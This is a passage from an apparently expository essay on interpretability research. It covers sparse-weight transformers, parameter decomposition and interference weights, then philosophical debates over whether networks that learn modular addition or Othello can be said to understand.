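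Gao and colleagues ran further checks, including the bracket predictions, but they concede that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. This test replaces each supposedly irrelevant unit with values it takes on other inputs, not just with its average, and requires units with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable. The quote and bracket circuits are still convincing, but the finding that circuits are 16 times smaller is less secure because it depends on the pruning method for every task.

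### What single weights do

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual non-zero weights without choosing a task. They set one weight at a time to zero, found where in ordinary text the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write short Python functions describing those places. They generated about 100 candidate descriptions per weight and kept the best.

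To score a description, they switched the weight off everywhere except where the description applied. They then did the reverse:

```
recovery = 1 − (L_match − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)
inverse  = 1 − (L_other − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)
score    = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse
```

L₀ is the model's normal loss, and L_off is its loss with the weight switched off everywhere. L_match is the loss with the weight on only where the description applies, and L_other is the loss with the weight on only where it doesn't. If these losses are 2.3400, 2.3410, 2.3401 and 2.3409, respectively, then recovery is 0.9 and inverse is 0.1, so the score is 0.9. A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. The limit on coverage is needed because the description "everywhere" would have perfect recovery.

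The tests covered OpenAI's sparse model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model:

| Model | Same text | New text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

According to the abstract, 12 to 31% of the non-zero weights sampled have a single short description, but the strictest test gives about 10 to 15% of these weights for the sparse models. That test uses ten further samples of text and counts a weight only if its average score is reliably high. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order.

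Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training text. The large gap between them shows that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, but the dense model may still have interpretable parts. We wouldn't expect its individual weights to have clear roles even if it followed a simple rule, because the axes of its residual stream are largely a convention.

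Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the great majority of weights in the sparse models have explanations if one includes the zeros. This is true but means little, since about 98 or 99% of the weights are zero.

One weight in the OpenAI model matters almost only at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that responds to numbers has nine incoming weights, with different ones mattering for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron that responds to verbs such as "whispered" also has negative weights that suppress "thought" and "believed". A neuron that seems to have one function can combine several narrower ones.

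Most descriptions are lists of tokens, sometimes with a condition on a neighbouring token. For one weight in the circuit that closes strings, the best description based on the current token alone scored −0.98, because a quote mark by itself doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Allowing the description to use up to eight earlier tokens raised the score to 0.83. Even a good description identifies only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

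### Splitting dense weights into pieces

For dense models, Goodfire's approach is to split the weights along directions that needn't follow the axes. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of pieces:

```
W  = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ
W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …
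```

Each piece reads one direction, v, and writes to one direction, u. Δ is a small remainder. The four-by-four matrix of ones would be a single piece, although it has no zeros. Sparsity here means the network needs only a few pieces for any one input, whatever the individual weights look like.

For every token in a text, a helper network estimates how necessary each piece is, from 0 to 1. In the altered matrix W′, each m can take any value from that estimate up to 1, so the method leaves a necessary piece alone and can weaken or remove an unnecessary one. Training adjusts the pieces so that as few as possible are necessary and the model's output barely changes when the others are weakened in any combination. A separate penalty favours pieces that are rarely necessary.

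Checking every combination would take too long, so the method tries random ones and also runs an adversarial search for the combination that does the most damage. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the score for a word and another subtracts 5. Ordinary pruning could discard both as irrelevant, because removing them together leaves the score unchanged. But removing only one shifts the score by 5, so this method has to count both as necessary.

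Braun and colleagues applied the method to an ordinary dense transformer with four layers and 67 million weights. They left out the tables that convert tokens to and from vectors and divided the other 24 matrices into pieces. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 pieces available, with an average of 205 for each token. Quadrupling the number available didn't increase the number used, whereas sparse autoencoders often split their features further as they get larger. This suggests the pieces reflect something about the network and not just the method's settings.

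The pieces don't reproduce the original network perfectly. The original network's loss was 2.71, and it rose to 2.84 when the researchers weakened unnecessary pieces at random. With only the necessary pieces, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original network had reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training computation, so the missing part is substantial.

The method is also weak against an attacker who searches long enough for damaging combinations. The predictions still roughly resembled the originals after 20 steps of searching, but bore no resemblance to them after 160. Braun and colleagues argue that perfect robustness isn't necessary, because an attacker can exploit random noise in unused parts of a network, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

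### Six pieces or 150

A single prediction shows why the search for damage matters. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues looked for the pieces behind this prediction in two ways, with and without the adversarial search:

| Circuit | Only its pieces | Others weakened at random | Worst combination found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces, ordinary search | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
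| 150 pieces, adversarial search | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Some of the six pieces carry the information that a princess is female to the next position, and others make a pronoun more likely after the verb "lost". They also work for "The lady lost". But the six pieces give "her" a higher probability than the whole network does, so they leave out the parts that favour other words. If other parts of the network are partly active, the prediction can collapse.

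This supports Drori's criticism with a different method and a dense model. It also suggests that the smallest circuit for a task can poorly describe how the network performs it. The six pieces belong to the main pathways in the larger circuit, so the simple explanation is partly correct.

Closing an angle bracket after "< u , v" gives a similar result, with 14 pieces from the ordinary search and 158 from the adversarial one. When the researchers removed the pieces that write the third attention layer's output, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.02, while that of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279. The network apparently still had the information that some bracket was open, but no longer which kind.

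Other pieces work across several attention heads. Two pairs of them follow recognisable but rough rules. One pair makes most of the heads in a layer attend to recent tokens, and removing its query piece sharply reduces this attention. The other responds to phrases such as "it is", but sometimes links an "is" to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

Braun and colleagues also edited a piece by hand to make the model turn emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects. Ordinary retraining with LoRA on 947 examples did better, and the researchers say they chose an easy case. Still, they used what they had learned about one piece to change a specific behaviour, which is difficult to do from the raw weights.

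### Large weights with no useful role

Superposition also makes it harder to read weights directly. If features have overlapping directions, some connections will be large only because the network doesn't have enough dimensions to keep the features apart. Researchers at Anthropic call these interference weights.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for them in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They calculated "virtual weights", which measure the direct effect of one component on another. The virtual weight from an input token to an output token is the product of the direction the input writes to and the direction the output reads from.

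The model has 4,096 tokens, so there are about 16.8 million virtual weights from input tokens to output tokens. But each token's direction has only 256 coordinates, and the two tables of directions contain about 2.1 million numbers in total, so the network can't set all the virtual weights independently. For example, if three features in a plane have directions 120 degrees apart, each pair has an overlap of −½, whether or not the two features are related.

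The clearest case in the trained model involves the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. A researcher who treated the largest weights as the model's rules would conclude that it had learned a false rule, that "utions" follows "IN".

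The weight does little harm because other parts of the model push the score for "utions" down. Turner and colleagues measure how much a weight affects the predictions with a quantity they call effectiveness:

```
effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)
```

Here a lists how much the virtual weight adds to each token's score, and the variance is calculated with each token counted in proportion to its probability p. If a virtual weight adds 1 to the score of a token with probability q, the variance is q(1 − q). Its effectiveness, which is half the variance, is 0.125 when q is 0.5 but only 0.00005 when q is 0.0001, so the same change is 2,500 times less effective when the model already gives the token a very low probability.

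Helpfulness is measured separately, as the average rise in loss when a weight is removed. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful, while moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. The size of a virtual weight was a much less reliable guide to its helpfulness. Sometimes the largest weights are the right ones, as for a feature that responds to Chinese text and strongly favours the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

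Large weights can also cancel out. One feature responds to line breaks in code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Position also affects the feature through attention, and the two effects add up to a nearly constant value. The weights that matter are negative ones that stop the feature from responding to other kinds of blank space.

If a dense network approximates a larger sparse one, removing the interference should leave a sparse network that people can read. Turner and colleagues partly achieved this. To cover the whole model, they replaced the MLP's neurons with 4,096 learned features and calculated all 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01. But in a random sample, nearly half of the weights were helpful on average. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would require about 2.4% of the virtual weights,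 or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of weights in the original network.

They conclude that the model is still dense in these coordinates and suspect that better features would make it sparser. The results are equally consistent with a computation that isn't very sparse in any coordinates. The model was also still improving when training stopped, so longer training might have reduced some of the harmful weights, but it couldn't have removed the shortage of dimensions.

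### Whether sparse training reveals or changes the solution

Gao and colleagues have some evidence that sparse and dense models learn similar things. Tokens that are hard for one are usually hard for the other, and the correlation is about as strong as it is between two dense models with different random starts. But models can perform similarly using different mechanisms, so an experiment that links the two kinds of model directly provides more relevant evidence.

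The researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They then changed a unit for quote type in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit, for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense model therefore uses some of the same information. But the researchers had trained the sparse model to imitate the dense one, and the edits don't show that the two models follow the same steps.

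The sparsity constraint probably also changes what a network learns. In modular addition, holding attention constant was enough to switch networks from the clock algorithm to the pizza algorithm. Setting 999 of every 1,000 weights to zero is a much stronger intervention. It rules out solutions that need many small contributions, and dense networks seem to use such solutions often.

Sparse training probably does both. It restricts training to solutions with few connections, and for simple tasks a dense network may use much the same solution. For harder tasks, it is better to treat a sparse circuit as a hypothesis about the dense network and test it there, as was done with the long-list prediction.

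### Whether the parts are rules or geometry

The quote circuit is nearly a discrete rule, since only the sign of the copied value matters. The bracket circuit is also a rule, but it works on a continuous quantity. Gao and colleagues tried restricting every unit in their circuits to two values. This often worked, but some units, including those for nesting depth, seem to need more. So even networks under strong pressure to be simple contain both rules and graded quantities.

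None of these studies found anything as elaborate as the curve Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters, but their methods make such curves hard to find. Sparse training discourages a network from spreading one variable over many axes, as a curve in six dimensions requires. The descriptions of single weights are functions that return true or false, so they suit on-off conditions better than quantities that change smoothly.

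Parameter decomposition has a similar limitation. Each of its pieces reads one direction and writes to one direction, but rotating points around a circle needs at least two of each, so the decomposition would have to split a rotation into two or more pieces. Braun and colleagues have a way of grouping pieces that work together but rarely used it, because single pieces were already easy to interpret. Someone looking at the pieces one by one could mistake a rotation for a list of separate rules, much as sparse autoencoders turned the curve of rhymes into a list of unrelated topics.

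## Whether these accounts allow networks to understand

The dispute over whether networks learn surfaces, programs or symbols is often also a dispute about whether they understand anything. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) describes arguments over memorisation and interpolation as proxies for this question, and says the confusion arises partly because people rarely define understanding.

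A common argument against understanding has three premises:

1. A trained network only fits a surface to its data.
2. A system that only fits a surface doesn't represent the rules or causes that produced the data.
3. Understanding requires representing those rules or causes.

The argument that a trained network doesn't understand assumes that networks only fit surfaces and that a fitted surface can't represent anything more general. Furman and others who think networks learn programs reject the first assumption, while Freeborn and the philosopher Cameron Buckner reject the second. Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, defines understanding by how much a person can work out from a short description, and doesn't separately require rules or causes.

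A network can fit a curve and run an algorithm at the same time, so showing that it fits a curve doesn't show that it does nothing else. Freeborn accepts that a plain ReLU network is literally a curve fitter. Its function consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and everything it has learned is in the shape of that function. But the network that adds modulo 113 produces its surface of scores over the grid of inputs by running a compact algorithm.

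The same network is a good test case for definitions of understanding, because researchers know how it works. At first it only memorised the 30% of pairs it trained on. Later it computed answers by adding angles on circles, and got nearly every pair right. "Before" and "after" below refer to these stages.

### Ma on memorising and understanding

Ma's theory of learning centres on compression, but he seems to think that understanding takes something more. The programme's summary of his December 2025 interview, *The Mathematical Foundations of Intelligence* (2025), gives his view of language models as "LLMs Don't Understand—They Memorize". It reasons that text is already human knowledge, compressed when people turned experience into words. A language model applies to those words the same mechanism that people use to learn from raw data, so it could end up with a very efficient memory of what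 people have written. The interview contrasts this empirical knowledge with scientific knowledge, which requires a leap to abstraction. It also gives the example of systems that can reconstruct a three-dimensional scene but fail at basic spatial reasoning.

The modular-addition network clearly memorises before it generalises. The later stage is harder to classify. The network's method works on the 70% of pairs left out of its training data, so it has learned more than an efficient record of that data. But it can't state the rule or prove it, and it can't add modulo 114, because it has only 113 possible answers. Ma's distinction can't settle the case without specifying which of these abilities count as abstraction.

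### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) use models' behaviour to argue that they lack understanding, so their case doesn't depend on what networks fit. They first explain why exams work for people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake with every haiku, so a few questions are enough to expose it.

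They define an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks every relevant statement or example as valid or invalid. Each concept has exactly one correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can get entirely right only by having the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets a whole keystone right but has an incorrect interpretation. The cases it gets wrong are called potemkins, after the fake villages.

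Their main experiment treated a correct definition as the keystone. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, to write an example under certain constraints, and to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit:

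| Task | Overall failure rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2-VL) |

The classification figures are doubled so that guessing scores 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models misjudged about 27% of the examples. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

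All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. But the point about exams doesn't depend on the rates. If models can go wrong in ways that people don't, a test designed for people may not work on models.

The argument is weaker where it assumes that people who pass a keystone must understand. Wilkenfeld describes a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam. The student could have written it out perfectly, but he would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. This example doesn't show that the models understand, since the student didn't understand the proof either, but it does show that people can also recite something without being able to use it.

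For modular addition, the relevant statements have the form a + b = c, and there are about 1.4 million of them. If a person got several thousand randomly chosen sums right, we would conclude that they knew the rule, because hardly anyone could memorise so many answers. Before generalising, the network gets about 3,830 right and fails on most of the rest, so it has potemkin understanding. After generalising, its interpretation is correct almost everywhere. But a table of all 12,769 answers would do just as well, because this definition does not depend on how a system gets its answers.

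### Abstraction by transforming a surface

Buckner argued in 2018 that the layers of image-classifying networks repeatedly convert pictures of a category into new formats that are less and less sensitive to irrelevant variation, such as an object's position or pose. He calls this transformational abstraction. In geometric terms, this is the uncrumpling that Chollet describes, so reshaping manifolds would be a way of forming general categories such as "chair".

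This is a good reply to the claim that a fitted surface can't represent anything general. It is a weaker reply to the claim that understanding requires rules or causes, because a representation can stay the same when a chair's pose changes without containing anything about what makes a chair stable.

In addition modulo 113, each answer has 113 pairs. For example, 100 + 20 and 3 + 4 both give 7. The memorising network need not treat these pairs alike. The later network sends all 113 to the same angle on each circle, discarding everything about the pair except its sum. This is abstraction in roughly Buckner's sense, even though the numbers entered the network as unrelated tokens, with no surface to untangle.

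### Understanding as compression

Under Wilkenfeld's definition, one person understands an object better than another in a given context to the extent that the first has a representation and a process that together generate more information about the object from a shorter, accurate description. The information must be of a kind that is useful in that context and must include some information about what is relevant there.

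He measures the length of a description as the length of a general hypothesis plus the length of whatever it leaves unexplained. His student who memorised the proof had a long description that generated only that proof. A logician can reconstruct that proof and many others from a few remembered facts and methods.

A list of answers to the 3,830 memorised sums takes about 26,000 bits, at 6.8 bits per answer, and generates no others. The trigonometric method needs some formulas, plus five frequencies that take fewer than 30 bits to specify. It generates all 12,769 answers, which would take about 87,000 bits to list. These figures describe the two methods, not the network's weights, whose number didn't change. If Wilkenfeld's definition applies to networks, this one understands addition modulo 113 far better after generalising than before. The definition's relevance clause is hard to apply because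 the network has only one task.

But Wilkenfeld describes understanding as a state of persons, which helps him answer the objection that someone could shorten a proof without understanding it, by storing a rule for the repeated symbols and memorising the rest. He replies that a computer might compress a proof that way but a person hardly could, so the compression people use tends to involve understanding. Without the restriction to persons, his definition would attribute some understanding to a compressed file and the program that unpacks it.

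Anyone who extends the definition to networks therefore needs another way to exclude useless compression. *Compressing Graphs* combines compression with the idea that what is understood is a graph, so both the connections between facts and the length of the description matter. That would exclude the trick with repeated symbols, which doesn't capture how the steps of the proof depend on one another.

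### Levels of understanding in a model

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, also start from connections. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each with a mechanism that researchers can look for:

- Conceptual understanding emerges when a model forms features, as directions in its activations, that connect different manifestations of a single entity or property.
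- State-of-the-world understanding emerges when it learns contingent factual connections between features and keeps track of changes in the world.
- Principled understanding emerges when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them.

Their example of a concept is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model does, which correlation alone wouldn't show.

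Their example of tracking the world is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or the board. The researchers withheld all games with one particular opening, a quarter of the possible games, and the model still predicted legal moves in them. Probes could recover the contents of the squares from its activations, with error rates as low as 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to change the colour of a disc, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

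A sceptic can point out that an expert could also find jet streams in the output of a climate model that has no variable for them, and nobody would say the climate model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply partly that simple linear probes work on Othello-GPT if they label each disc "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The editing experiment is the better reply, because it shows that Othello-GPT uses the information. The model seems to rely less on its representation of the board towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler shortcuts are then good enough.

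Beckmann and Queloz treat the modular-addition network as a case of principled understanding. At first the network only stores answers. Later in training, a single circuit based on facts about angles connects those answers and extends to new ones. Sums aren't contingent facts about the world, so the middle level of understanding doesn't really apply, and a network can apparently reach the top level without it. Beckmann and Queloz call this understanding crystallised because the circuit stays fixed once training ends. Fluid understanding would be finding a new principle while working on a problem, which ARC tasks are meant to test.

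Large language models mix these levels. Beckmann and Queloz think the same model can use a general circuit for one task and shallow heuristics for another, so they don't expect a single answer to whether a model understands.

### Freeborn's four conditions

Freeborn proposes a definition that could apply to a person, a network or an organisation. A system understands a property of some target to the extent that it meets four conditions:

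- Part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- That model systematically tracks the property without memorising it.
- Suitable bridge principles, meaning stable links such as the encoding of inputs, connect the terms of the model to the target.
- The system can use the model to derive, at least approximately, facts about the property.

One can test for memorisation by changing something that shouldn't affect the answer. In modular addition, adding 1 to one number and subtracting 1 from the other leaves the sum unchanged, so 100 + 20 becomes 101 + 19. Of the 113 pairs with any given sum, about 34 on average were in the training data. A system that only memorised would get those right and most of the other 79 wrong, so it fails the second condition. After generalising, the network gets nearly all of them right. The links between tokens and numbers are the same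 before and after it generalises, and the network derives its answer by choosing the highest score.

Freeborn trained his own version, a two-layer transformer that saw 60% of the pairs, and it showed the same delayed change. A Fourier transform of its scores was concentrated on a few frequencies, as expected if the scores depend mainly on the sum. He considers this an especially clear case of understanding, though a limited one, because the network has no general grasp of arithmetic.

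In another example, Freeborn trained a network with 4,481 weights and biases to fit the surface of a doughnut. The network predicted a value at each point in space, and the points with value zero formed the surface. The training data contained no explicit reference to holes, but the learned surface had exactly one. Freeborn concludes that the system understands that the surface has one hole.

This example is less convincing than modular addition because a separate program extracted the surface and counted its holes. Freeborn's fourth condition excludes analysis that only an investigator performs, yet he describes the extraction program both as part of the system and as the investigator's tool. If the program is the investigator's tool, the network represents a shape with a hole but doesn't derive how many holes there are. The example still counts against the second premise of the argument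 from curve fitting, because the network learned a global fact about the shape from local values.

Freeborn calls his definition of understanding deliberately thin. It leaves out consciousness and doesn't require a grasp of causes, so someone who thinks understanding does require a grasp of causes can accept his results and still deny that these networks understand. That disagreement is about the third premise, so further study of the weights won't resolve it.

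### When two networks behave the same

In a 1981 thought experiment, Ned Block imagined "Blockhead", a machine that gives intelligent answers by looking them up in an enormous table. If Blockhead doesn't understand, behaviour alone can't be enough for understanding. A complete table for addition modulo 113 works the same way on a smaller scale. It passes every test that uses ordinary inputs, but it fails Freeborn's condition about memorising.

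The training of the modular-addition network is a less artificial example. While memorised answers still hid the network's trigonometric method, the test scores gave researchers no reason to expect improvement, but those who could see the circuit had one.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) argues that a network can behave well even when its internal representations are poorly organised. It suggests that gradient descent tends to produce representations that are fractured and entangled. In a fractured representation, information that belongs together is split into disconnected and redundant pieces. In an entangled one, functions that should be independent interfere with each other. The paper compares small networks that each draw a single image, some found by an open-ended evolutionary search and others trained by gradient descent. Both kinds of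 network produced the same images, but those trained by gradient descent were much more disorganised inside. Because the networks were so small, the comparison doesn't establish how common the problem is in large models.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) develops the hypothesis by distinguishing observation from intervention. Two representations can produce the same outputs on the usual data but respond differently when someone changes part of the system. For example, rotating the sum by one step on every circle in the modular-addition network should raise all its answers by one. Making the same change in a lookup table would require rewriting all 12,769 entries.

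Freeborn agrees that fractured representations are common, but he concludes that the networks still have understanding, though it is fractured. In his view, gradient descent often finds a patchwork of local solutions first, and once the loss is low, further training does little to reorganise it. He adds that much human understanding is also piecemeal. For example, a physicist doesn't use Newton's laws to catch a ball, and would probably miss it on the moon, where gravity is weaker.

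This reply seems right about the definition, since Freeborn's version of understanding comes in degrees, but the practical concern remains. A network with a patchwork inside may be harder to edit or retrain, and may fail on inputs nobody thought to test. Someone who cares only about behaviour can accept this, because these are differences in behaviour under a wider range of conditions. We have to choose between judging the answers and judging how the system produces them only in the case of the complete table, which has no untested inputs.

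### What sparse weights add

People sometimes confuse the claim that compact weights make a network easier for us to understand with the claim that they show the network itself understands something. These claims differ because a simple network can be easy for us to understand without understanding anything itself.

Suppose someone builds a network by hand to store the 3,830 training answers. It has 226 inputs, one for each possible value of each number, and 113 outputs. One neuron handles each training pair. The neuron for 100 and 20 computes

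```
ReLU(x₁₀₀ + y₂₀ − 1)
```

where x₁₀₀ is 1 if the first number is 100, y₂₀ is 1 if the second is 20, and both are otherwise 0. The neuron therefore outputs 1 for that pair and 0 for every other. Its only outgoing weight leads to the answer 7. Each neuron uses 3 of its 339 possible connections, so more than 99% of the weights are zero.

This network is easy to read, but it has no answer for the other 8,900 or so pairs. It fails all the definitions above for the same reasons as the memorising network, and every new training pair would need another neuron. The weights of the trained network that generalised are hard to read directly, but that network meets Freeborn's conditions and, on Beckmann and Queloz's account, has principled understanding.

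Beckmann and Queloz likewise distinguish understanding in a model from understanding with it. Freeborn makes the related point that probes help people find out what a network represents but aren't part of how it works. If a network tracks the state of an Othello board, it does so whether or not anyone can read its activations.

Compression in a broader sense is more closely connected with understanding. Freeborn considers it necessary, because a system that compresses nothing has only memorised, but he doesn't consider it sufficient. An image classifier can compress its training data very well by relying on the background of each picture, and then fail when the background changes. Small weights don't show that a network found a rule either, since weight decay also shrinks weights that were never useful.

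Redundancy can be evidence against understanding. Duplicate neurons are harmless, but a network can also have redundant weights because it learned the same skill separately for different situations, without learning what they have in common. Kumar and colleagues describe this kind of fracturing. Measuring how many weights can be removed from a network doesn't distinguish these two kinds of redundancy.

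Sparse weights are more useful for checking whether a network meets a definition of understanding. For example, the bracket circuit in the sparse model for Python code let researchers predict the model's mistakes on long nested lists, which was evidence that its grasp of nesting was limited.
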